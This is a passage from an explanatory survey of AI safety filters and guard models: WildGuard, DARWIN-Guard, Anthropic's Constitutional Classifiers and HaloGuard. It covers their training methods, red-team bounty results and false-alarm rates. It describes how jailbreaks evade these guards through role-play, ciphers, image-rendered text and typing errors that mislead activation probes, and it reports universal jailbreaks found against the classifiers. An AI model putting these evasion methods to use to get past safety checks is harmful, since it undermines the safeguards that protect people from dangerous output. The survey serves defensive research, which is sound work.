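The guard's share still overstates its effect, because the model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. Measuring the effect requires comparing the same system with and without the guard. WildGuard blocked 28–30 of every 100 disguised requests, but successful attacks fell by only 9–20 per 100. On average, about half of the requests it blocked seem to have been attacks that would have failed without it.

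In the last row of the table, the researchers gave the guard the plain request without its disguise, which no real operator would have. Only 1% of attacks then succeeded, compared with 25–48% when the guard received the attacker's actual message. Zhang and colleagues warn that testers can do this by accident, because one widely used benchmark stores the plain and disguised versions side by side without marking which one the attacker sends. They found no published results inflated by this mistake, apart from their own earlier measurements of another defence.

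The placeholder row is an extreme case of excess invariance. In a related test on another model, WildGuard blocked all 100 plain harmful requests when they were sent as text and none when the same words were sent as images. WildGuard can't read images, so it passed every image request, including 200 harmless ones. A guard that reads images blocked 99 of the 100 harmful requests in either form.

The main model's refusals can hide such a failure by the guard. When the requests arrived as images, the text-only guard blocked none of the 100, but InternVL3, the main model, refused 91. With the image-reading guard, the system refused all 100, and the guard blocked 99 of them. Any test of a complete system, including the red-teaming of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers in the next chapter, raises the same question of whether the guard or the main model stopped a request.

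### Disguising harmless prompts as well

If only the harmful prompts in a training set are disguised, a guard can learn that a disguise means harm. Qi and colleagues trained DARWIN-Guard on disguised prompts, both harmful and harmless. They started from Qwen3Guard 8B and built an automated attacker with a pool of disguising strategies. The pool grew from 50 strategies to 200 as the attacker collected them from public sources, combined and altered them, and revised those that failed. The attacker added a new strategy only if it worked on a separate test model at least 80% of the time.

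Training ran for 20 rounds:

1. The attacker disguises harmful prompts to make the current guard pass them, and harmless prompts to make it flag them.
2. It makes up to 20 attempts per prompt and stops at the first one that fools the guard. If none does, it keeps the last.
3. Another model discards any version that changes the task or the true label.
4. The guard trains on the remaining disguised prompts together with the plain originals, and the next round attacks the updated guard.

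Let *x* be a plain prompt, *x̃* its disguised version and *y* the true label, which both versions share. The guard *G* with adjustable weights *θ* minimises

*L*(*θ*) = mean[CE(*G*(*x̃*), *y*)] + *λ* · mean[CE(*G*(*x*), *y*)].

CE is cross-entropy, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability the guard gives to the correct label. The weight *λ* was 1, so plain and disguised prompts counted equally. If the guard gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for a plain prompt and 0.2 for its disguised version, the pair adds 0.1 + 1.6 = 1.7 to the loss. Unlike the consistency penalty of Pinneri and Louizos, this loss approaches zero only if the guard gets both versions right.

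Each round used 25 harmful and 225 harmless disguised prompts, plus the same numbers of plain ones. Because 10% of the prompts in both groups were harmful, knowing that a prompt was disguised didn't help predict its label. Particular disguise strategies could still have been more common among harmful prompts.

Across nine collections of harmful prompts, DARWIN-Guard caught 95.0% on average, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard and 89.0% for YuFeng-XGuard. On JailbreakHub, it caught 95.2%, compared with 80.4% for Qwen3Guard. It also passed nearly all the harmless prompts in six sets of exam and everyday questions. On harder harmless prompts, it passed 97.6% of those in XSTest and 80.0% of those in JailbreakBench, compared with 94.0% and 59.0% for YuFeng-XGuard.

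Removing parts of the harmless training data shows how much it matters. PIQA is a set of questions about everyday physical tasks.

| Training data | PIQA questions passed | Harmless JailbreakBench prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Harmless prompts not disguised | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No harmless prompts | 58.2% | 25.0% |

Both reduced versions caught more harmful prompts than the full method. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that these versions may flag more prompts in general rather than detect intent better. On a test with only harmful prompts, the worst of the three guards would have scored higher than the full one.

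These results don't quite confirm that the guard stopped using disguise as a clue. PIQA questions have no disguise, so a guard that had learned only to flag disguised prompts would let them through. Yet the version trained without disguised harmless prompts flagged 18.5% of the questions. Disguising the harmless prompts must have had a broader effect, perhaps making the guard less inclined to flag anything. A direct test would measure false alarms on disguised harmless prompts, but none of the eight harmless test sets was built from such prompts.

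Training against a changing attacker also helped. The guard caught 89.6% of harmful prompts on average when trained on a fixed set of disguised prompts from the final attacker, and 91.7% when trained against an attacker that ignored its feedback. The researchers don't report false positive rates for these variants, so some of the difference could come from a shift in the guard's threshold.

The best evidence on unfamiliar jailbreaks comes from types of attack that the researchers kept out of training. They generated the attack prompts once and didn't adapt them to any guard. As the strategy pool grew from 50 to 200, the share of these attacks that got past the guard fell from 54% to 26%. When the pool stayed at 50, the share was 49%. Even 26% is about five times the miss rate on the public collections.

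Attackers who adapt are more dangerous. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, the automated attacker got 99.7% of requests past the original Qwen3Guard, in fewer than three attempts on average. Qi and colleagues report that later guards resisted earlier attackers better, but that newly developed attacks still exposed weaknesses.

### Teaching an assistant to see through the disguise

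Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, trained the assistant instead of a separate guard. Their method relies on an assistant's tendency to refuse a plain harmful request even when it would answer a disguised version.

It uses two copies of the assistant. The student sees the disguised request *x̃* and writes a response. The teacher, whose weights never change, sees the plain request *x* and rates how likely it would have been to write each token of that response. For token *yₜ*, the training signal is

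*δₜ* = log *P*(student writes *yₜ*, given *x̃*) − log *P*(teacher writes *yₜ*, given *x*),

where both probabilities also take the earlier tokens of the response into account. Suppose the student starts to comply with a word to which it gives a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives it 0.005. Then *δₜ* is log 100, or about 4.6, and training makes that word less likely. "On-policy" means that the student keeps learning from responses it writes itself as it changes. The older method used for comparison trains the assistant to copy refusals that the teacher wrote beforehand.

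DARWIN-Guard learns from labels, while Han and colleagues use the assistant's own reaction to the plain request as the training target. Pinneri and Louizos also trained guards on the guards' own judgements, but Han and colleagues take the target from the version of the request that the model is most likely to handle correctly.

The researchers trained three assistants on 100 harmful requests and disguised versions of them, then trained a new attacker against each assistant. Each attacker had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 unfamiliar harmful requests. The table shows how often the attackers succeeded and how the assistants scored on three tests of general ability.

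| Assistant and training | Attacks that succeeded | Science questions | Mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, stored refusals | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, on-policy | 0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, stored refusals | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
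| Qwen3 8B, on-policy | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, untrained | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, stored refusals | 0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, on-policy | 0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

On-policy training almost eliminated successful attacks. It usually harmed capabilities less than training on stored refusals, which left gpt-oss-20b able to do very little. But Qwen3 8B still lost 19 points on science questions and 22 on mathematics, which is more than the "minimal" degradation described in the paper's title.

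The attacks were also fairly narrow. A single small model wrote them, starting from examples of role-play and invented scenarios, and none used ciphers. Qi and colleagues' attacker succeeded 92–100% of the time against four other assistants trained against evolving attackers, so resistance to one adaptive attacker may not carry over to another.

Han and colleagues tested the effect on harmless requests much less directly than the effect on attacks. The three ability tests would reveal an assistant that refuses everything, but they contain no harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Every pair in the jailbreak training was harmful, so the training did not discourage the assistant from refusing requests simply because they involved fiction. The assistant might therefore refuse to help a novelist write about a character getting into their own locked car, just as it would refuse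 someone using a story to ask how to break into a neighbour's car.

The paper directly tests for needless refusals only in other models, which the researchers had trained to mention relevant safety facts. On harmless questions about the same subjects, two of those models did at least as well as before that training, while Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81, where 1 is best. The test counts only one-sentence refusals as failures, so it would miss a longer answer that avoids the question.

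The method could include harmless pairs without any change to its formula. The teacher would normally answer a plain harmless request, and training would then push the student to answer the disguised version too.

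## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has paid people to spend thousands of hours trying to break its filters, while the guards in the previous chapter were tested against fixed collections of jailbreaks or automated attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version of these filters, designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that reliably get detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field such as chemical weapons.

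### From written rules to training data

The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary English. One list describes harmful content, such as help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A longer list describes harmless content, such as school chemistry, medicines and cleaning products. The longer list also includes fake IDs and bank fraud, because this classifier is only meant to detect chemical weapons.

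A language model without safety training writes questions covering the harmful and harmless lists, then answers them. A program makes altered copies of this text by translating it, paraphrasing it or adding known jailbreak techniques. Each copy keeps its original label, so the copies train the classifier for invariance. The harmless list helps with sensitivity because some of its entries, such as very basic or vague information about chemical weapons, are close to harmful ones.

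Training on the examples generated from the harmless list improved detection of jailbreaks by more than 40%. The researchers set thresholds according to how many harmless queries the classifier flagged. A classifier trained on few harmless chemistry questions presumably gives them high scores, so its threshold has to be higher and more attacks score below it.

The system has an input classifier, which reads the prompt, and an output classifier, which reads only the answer. After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the answer at that token.

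Anthropic also instructs the classifiers to flag any attempt to communicate in a cipher or other code, whatever the message's content. Most of the open guards in the previous chapter did badly on encoded text. Anthropic avoids that difficulty by making the use of a code itself a violation. Under this policy, it would be correct to flag even a harmless coded message.

### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

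The first large test used a prototype built from the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten harmful questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that refuses so much can resist attacks even if it is not good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

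Sharma and colleagues also measured how much the classifiers contributed and how much came from the main model's own refusals. They reran a random tenth of the participants' prompts with different safeguards in place:

| Safeguards | Prompts that produced a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| The model's safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

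The classifiers therefore stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The rate without safeguards is low, probably because many participants changed the questions to get them past the filter. Attackers who faced only the model's safety training would have written different prompts, so the table may understate how effective that training is.

The researchers then improved the method with a longer harmless list, more training data and more kinds of altered copies. The new method refused about 1.74% of traffic when applied to the same subject as the prototype, and it let through fewer of the recorded attacks than the prototype. Moving a threshold can't reduce both errors, so the new classifiers must have been better at separating harmful from harmless text. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the participants had aimed their attacks at the prototype.

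The paper's best-known figures come from a version that covers only chemical weapons. In automated tests, this version reduced the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and increased computation by 23.7%. According to Anthropic, participants in a bug bounty eventually found one universal jailbreak for the first generation.

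### Judging the answer in context

If an exchange is harmful only as a whole, an input classifier can pass the prompt and an output classifier can pass the answer. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with the exchange classifier described in the first chapter. They did this without special training, by continuing to run their ordinary input classifier on the exchange as the answer was generated.

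To compare the two designs, Anthropic set each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations and offered rewards for breaking them. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the older design over 695,000 queries, and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000. The rate per query fell by slightly more than half.

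These counts are small enough that the difference between the two designs could be due to chance. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of all the queries. If the designs were equally hard to break, it would account for about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities on average, and for two or fewer roughly 25% of the time. Even this calculation treats every query as an independent attempt, although one skilled attacker may account for several vulnerabilities.

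The two later systems in the paper also judge answers in context, so they add some evidence:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Real traffic refused | Computation, relative to the older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
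| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no harder to break than the older design, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. This comparison is less controlled than the first because the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems.

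The older design also protected a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this difference matters little because the classifiers mostly determine how hard a system is to break. The first generation's results support their argument, since the model's safety training had lowered the success rate only from 16% to 14%. But a more capable model might give better answers to disguised questions, which would make the exchange classifier look worse than it is.

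A more serious complication is that the two designs use classifiers of different sizes. The older design used a small model to judge the answers, while the exchange classifier uses the larger Claude Haiku 3.5, which is why it costs 50% more to run. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having a better model read the answers rather than from also showing it the prompt.

Still, the matched refusal rate on WildChat means that flagging more of everything can't explain why the exchange classifier stopped more attacks. On real traffic, it refused about half as much as the older design. If the difference in vulnerabilities is real, the classifier missed fewer attacks and wrongly refused less often, so it is better at separating harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

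### Two stages to save computation

Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, and nearly all are harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a cascade in which a small classifier screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which determines whether to refuse.

The larger classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the small one used about a third as much compute. The small classifier screened all traffic and sent about 10% on to the larger one. For every 100 exchanges, the first stage therefore used as much compute as running the larger classifier on about 33, and the second stage added another 10. This puts the first stage at 77% of the total, as the paper reports, so the researchers next looked for a way to screen with less compute.

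The whole system used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Replacing the old classifier with the newer model by itself reduced computation threefold, so splitting the work contributed less than a factor of two.

A cascade like this can't catch anything the first stage misses. If the small classifier passes on 98% of harmful exchanges and the larger one catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. Adding a first stage can reduce both false alarms and detections but can't increase either. The researchers therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their earlier tests.

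The cascade had about the same vulnerability rate per query as the exchange classifier. No participant in the bounty found a jailbreak that answered every target question in as much detail as an unguarded model. However, expert attackers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Reading the model's internal state

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reads numbers that the main model already computes while it writes. These numbers, called activations, represent the text so far. If *ψₜ* is the list of activations at token *t*, the probe's raw score is

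*zₜ* = *W* · *ψₜ* + *b*.

Training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*. The function σ, used in the chapter on other languages, converts the score into a probability of harm. The calculation takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

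Because the probe gives a new score after every token, a single misleading word could stop a harmless answer. To prevent this, training uses the average score of the last *M* tokens:

*z̄ₜ* = (1/*M*) · (*zₜ* + *zₜ₋₁* + … + *zₜ₋ₘ₊₁*), with *m* = *M*.

Averaging scores over about 16 tokens (*M* ≈ 16) gave the best results. Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it each score −4. Without averaging, the probe would assign that token a 99.97% probability of harm. The average is (8 − 60)/16 = −3.25, which gives about 4%. A passage that scores 2 at every token still averages 2, or 88%, so averaging preserves consistent evidence of harm. In use, the system instead keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

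Averaging makes the probe less sensitive to isolated words, but the probe must still react when a conversation turns harmful. The training labels make this harder because they apply to whole exchanges. If two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry lesson and only one moves on to a weapon, ordinary training would teach the probe to score the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful, because it appears once with each label.

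To avoid this, the researchers weighted the training penalty at each token by exp(*z̄ₜ*/*τ*), with *τ* = 1, and scaled the weights to add up to 1. A token scored at 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one scored at −3. The probe is barely penalised for giving the shared lesson a low score, even in the harmful conversation, as long as it gives a high score later. In a harmless conversation, one confident false alarm brings a heavy penalty. Averaging and weighting together worked better than either alone.

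On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier when both refused 0.1% of WildChat. The two also made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either one. The final system does this for exchanges that the probe finds suspicious, using the score

*z*(final) = 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(classifier).

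If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, for instance, the final score is 0.75, so a strong score from one can outweigh a weaker opposing score from the other.

### Typing errors can mislead a probe

A probe can classify a request differently after a small edit even when the main model interprets it just as well as before. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested this with ordinary typing errors. They trained probes on the open model Llama 3.1 8B to detect jailbreaks, prompt injections and other malicious requests, then added about three small errors to each message, such as hitting a neighbouring key or omitting a full stop. In a separate sample of edited prompts, some with far heavier errors, another language model judged the intent unchanged in about 95% of cases.

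Their simplest probe reads the activations only at the end of the user's message. With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless messages, it caught 97.4% of malicious messages that had no errors and 85.4% of those that did. The probe was excessively sensitive to the errors, and choosing a new threshold couldn't restore its original performance.

An error strongly changes the activations at the affected token, but most of the effect disappears within about ten tokens. The simplest probe was vulnerable because several errors were near the position it reads. Averaging helped, as expected. The table shows how many percentage points each probe's detection rate fell.

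| Probe | A few errors, mostly near the end | An error in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the last position only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Averages the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Gives more weight to informative tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |

The second probe is close to the one Anthropic trains. For a linear probe, scoring the average activation gives the same result as averaging the token scores. The smoothing Anthropic introduced to prevent false alarms therefore probably also protects against a few typing errors, but less well against errors throughout a message.

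David and colleagues did not test Anthropic's system, and several differences should help it. Its probe uses every layer of a much larger model, runs throughout the answer, and has a low threshold for escalating an exchange to the second classifier. A small drop in score would often leave a harmful exchange above that threshold. But if typing errors pushed the score below it, the exchange would never reach the second classifier.

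Training the simplest probe on messages with errors reduced its loss from 12.0 to 3.7 points. A better remedy, which reduced the loss to 0.6 points, was to add a short fixed text after the user's message and read the activations at the end of that text, where the effect of the errors had faded. The system discards the added text before the main model replies, so it doesn't affect the answer.

### The final system's results

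Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 queries. They found no universal jailbreak, even when answers needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's to count. Anthropic estimates that using the system to guard Claude Opus 4 adds about 1% more computation.

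These results show that the probe saved a lot of computation without an obvious loss of security, but not that it made the system harder to break. At the cascade's rate of 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, 198,000 queries would produce about 1.7, so finding only one is unsurprising. A universal jailbreak may also exist even if a bounty doesn't find one, as the experts who defeated the cascade had shown. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty's standard.

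Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals across a sample of 5,000 conversations, for a classifier that covered chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of queries flagged over a month, for a system that also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some of those flags may have been correct.

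A fairer comparison is with the paper's own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of real traffic. The final system refused 0.05%, about a third less, but slightly more than either the exchange classifier or the cascade.

### Why ordinary traffic says little about sensitivity

A flag rate of 0.05% means that few users notice the filter. It doesn't show whether the filter can distinguish a harmful chemistry question from a harmless one that uses the same words, because few people ask either. If one query in 10,000 were a harmless question close to the policy's boundary, flagging every such question would add only 0.01 percentage points to the flag rate.

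Red-teaming counts only harmful requests that get through, so it doesn't fill this gap. A filter that blocked every question about toxic chemicals might do well in both tests but would fail every matched pair on the subject.

The first generation's results show how much false alarms can rise near the boundary. Sharma and colleagues tested the chemical weapons classifiers on four kinds of material:

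- On ordinary Claude.ai traffic, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points.
- In WildChat conversations about chemistry, they blocked 3.4% beyond those the model had refused itself.
- On chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, they flagged 1.5%.
- On chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, they flagged 26.05%.

The GPQA questions are harmless exam questions, so the classifiers were apparently flagging advanced chemistry itself. At the same detection rate, larger classifiers usually flagged fewer of these questions, so part of the problem may be that small models are not good enough at chemistry.

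Cunningham and colleagues give no comparable figures for the final system, but they mention that the probe flagged more harmless science requests than the other classifiers, even though all of them refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Classifiers with the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations therefore weren't equally good near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests.

The training data may be partly responsible. For the chemical weapons classifiers, Sharma and colleagues left out the examples from automated red-teaming because the supposedly harmless ones were too similar to the harmful categories. They recommend checking that harmless examples are not so close to the boundary that their labels become unreliable. Wrong labels would harm training, but leaving out such examples also removes the cases that could teach a classifier where the boundary lies. Anthropic later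 listed targeted examples of this kind as future work, and HaloGuard, an open system inspired by Constitutional Classifiers, trains on matched pairs.

### Broader filters on newer models

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader filters. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic still runs its earlier classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, as it does on all its recent frontier models. New classifiers also detect whole topics, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When one of these new classifiers flags a request, a less capable model answers instead.

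The biology and chemistry filter was nearly a topic filter of the kind described in the first chapter. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it sent most requests on these subjects to the weaker model. All the new classifiers together still affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin." The same announcement reports a new cybersecurity classifier, trained after researchers at Amazon found a way past the old one. It blocks their technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine programming than the old one did.

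In August, by contrast, Anthropic made its biology classifier less restrictive. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. The number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%, so users could ask Fable 5 about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions.

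This could mean that the classifier got better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, as Anthropic says, but narrowing the safety margin would also reduce the number of flags without any such improvement. The company reports that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve good or bad purposes), but it gives no miss rate for either version. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so a scientist developing a drug can get the same verdict as someone planning to misuse the answer.

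## HaloGuard and training on matched harmful and harmless prompts

Anthropic left some harmless examples out of its training data because they were too close to the harmful ones. HaloGuard 1.0, a guard model that Astroware AI released in July 2026, relies on harmless examples like these. It checks only prompts and comes in two sizes, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, both built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 language models. Its developers wanted it to ignore how a prompt is written and react to what the user requests, and they tried to achieve both through the training data.

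### From a list of harms to pairs of prompts

The developers generated their data from a written constitution, as Anthropic did, but theirs covers far more than chemical weapons. Of its 46 policies, 29 cover harms such as violence and fraud, and 17 cover ordinary subjects such as cooking and programming. The policies divide into 2,940 narrow subcategories, many of which describe harmless requests. The violence policy, for instance, has 17 subcategories of harmful requests and 15 of harmless ones, such as business talk about crushing the competition.

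Each harmful subcategory lists the words it shares with legitimate requests and the legitimate subjects a guard is most likely to confuse with it. For arson, the words include "accelerant", and the subjects include fire investigation, forensic tests for accelerants and fire science teaching.

A language model then writes a harmful prompt and a harmless twin together. The twin keeps the topic and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary, but has a legitimate purpose. The developers allow nine types, including legal, historical, journalistic and forensic purposes. For example, a request for help setting a fire might be paired with a question about how investigators tell arson from an accident. This is the counterfactual data augmentation that Kaushik and colleagues tried on film reviews, with a language model in place of the crowd workers.

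Every harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart, because the developers' software won't build the dataset otherwise. The developers call the pairing exhaustive and one-to-one, but that isn't true of individual prompts. Of the roughly 900,000 generated prompts implied by their counts, 231,231 belong to a pair, so many of the harmless prompts on dangerous subjects seem to have no particular harmful partner.

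The final dataset has 1,259,451 prompts:

| Kind of prompt | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless, but close to a harmful subcategory | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Ordinary | 216,137 | 17.2% |

The harmless prompts near a boundary should stop the guard from flagging a nurse who asks about overdoses. The ordinary harmless prompts should stop it from flagging everyday messages because of a rude tone or odd formatting. Some of the ordinary prompts look like jailbreaks, with role-play or claims of authority, but ask for nothing harmful.

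The developers kept each prompt, its twin and all disguised or translated versions of either in the same part of the data. Otherwise the guard could be trained on a harmful prompt and tested on its twin, and recognising the topic would distort the score.

### Making form uninformative

Pairing harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic stops the topic from predicting the label, but style could still predict it. If the harmful prompts were all blunt one-liners and the harmless ones polished paragraphs, a guard could label nearly every training example correctly without considering the request. The developers therefore have the generator write both prompts in a pair in the length and tone of the same real prompt.

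HaloGuard also applies disguises to harmful and harmless prompts alike, as DARWIN-Guard does. The disguises include more than 60 jailbreak patterns, such as role-play and false claims of authority, and many automatic changes, such as encodings, JSON formatting and look-alike letters.

Bayes' rule shows why this matters. Let *h* be the share of training prompts that are harmful, *a* the share of harmful prompts that have a certain disguise, and *b* the share of harmless prompts that have it. The share of disguised prompts that are harmful is then

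*ha* / (*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*).

When *a* = *b*, this equals *h*, so the disguise is no evidence of whether a prompt is harmful. In HaloGuard's data, *h* is 0.35. If 10% of harmful prompts but only 1% of harmless ones were in JSON, 84% of the JSON prompts would be harmful, and the guard would learn to treat JSON as a sign of harm.

In the pool, 210,396 prompts have an automatic change, 74,419 have a jailbreak pattern and 25,558 have both. The developers don't split these counts by label, so *a* and *b* may still differ for some disguises.

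### An early version that flagged harmless Chinese

An early version of HaloGuard failed for the reason the formula describes, with language as the disguise. A guard trained only in English had missed many translated harmful prompts, so the developers added translations of the harmful prompts to the training data. They didn't translate any harmless ones, which made *b* zero for every language except English. The guard learned to treat non-Latin scripts as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence.

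To fix this, the developers translated harmful prompts and their matched harmless prompts into 46 languages besides English. Translation introduced new errors. In one case, a model refused in Swahili to translate a prompt. The developers' filter searched for English phrases, so it missed the refusal, which entered the data labeled harmless. They now compare each translation with typical refusals in several languages. They also use a model to check that translated harmful prompts are still harmful. In a trial on Amharic, this check rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks had found accurate, so they turned it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

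Too many harmless translations caused the opposite problem. In one build, they made up 65.6% of the data, and the guard caught fewer harmful English prompts. The developers then limited the number of prompts per subcategory in each language.

The HaloGuard paper reports roughly one harmful prompt for every harmless one in each language, but its own breakdown contradicts this. In English, 45.4% of the prompts are harmful, compared with between 25% and 36% in the other language groups. Language therefore still gives the guard some information about the label, and a language other than English is now a weak sign that a prompt is harmless.

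The table shows the guard's errors on PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark in 17 languages.

| Language | Harmless flagged, 0.8B | Harmful missed, 0.8B | Harmless flagged, 4B | Harmful missed, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Ten European languages | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
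| Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

These figures almost certainly come from PolyGuardPrompts, although the developers present them as a separate internal test and find it reassuring that the two tests give the same F1. The overall false positive rates are what the 17 PolyGuardPrompts languages would produce. The last two rows are labeled "Indic" and "Southeast Asian", and Hindi and Thai are the only PolyGuardPrompts languages from those regions. Lenin and colleagues, the same team, later used "Indic" to mean Hindi and "Southeast Asian" to mean Thai. PolyGuardPrompts includes none of the African languages in the training data.

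The remedy seems to have worked for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, since the guard flags harmless prompts in those languages about as often as in English. But it flags more than half of harmless prompts in Hindi and Thai.

The developers blame a shortage of harmful training prompts, saying that Indic and Southeast Asian languages have the smallest shares, at 28.7% and 30.1%. But the share for Chinese, Japanese and Korean is smaller, at 25.4%, and a shortage of harmful examples should make a guard flag too little rather than too much.

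That explanation better fits different results in *HaloGuard 1.0-4B*, Astroware's documentation page for the larger model. According to one paragraph there, the small model missed 52.3% of harmful prompts in Indic languages and 66.7% in Southeast Asian ones, while rarely flagging harmless prompts. If both sets of results come from one model at different thresholds, an operator can only choose whether speakers of these languages face more missed harmful prompts or more wrongly flagged harmless ones. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 was trained on other data and also did worst in Hindi and Thai, so the cause may lie partly in the Qwen3.5 base model or in the translated test prompts.

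### Results against larger guards

On seven English benchmarks, the 0.8B model has an average F1 of 90.9. It flags 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones. These results use a threshold of 0.65, according to Astroware's documentation page for the model, *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*. The very different error rates in the English row above suggest that the PolyGuardPrompts results used a lower threshold.

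The 4B model has an average F1 of 92.0 or 92.1, depending on the passage. The technical report's abstract gives a false positive rate of 3.5%, which one table pairs with a false negative rate of 9.6%. Another table gives 4.7% and 7.7%. Astroware acknowledges the conflict on the documentation page and uses the second pair. Depending on which pair is correct, the 4B model either raises fewer false alarms than the small model or misses less harm, but not both.

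The table compares F1 scores. It leaves out two benchmarks on which all of these guards score at least 98.7, but the averages include them.

| Guard | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat | WildGuardTest | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 1.0, 0.8B | 83.7 | 86.7 | 87.9 | 83.5 | 95.9 | 90.9 |
| HaloGuard 1.0, 4B | 87.4 | 88.0 | 89.2 | 84.5 | 96.2 | 92.1 |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 74.1 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 71.5 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
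| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 68.8 | 91.4 | 86.1 | 68.9 | 88.9 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, better mode for each benchmark | 81.3 | 91.4 | 86.1 | 82.8 | 88.9 | 90.0 |

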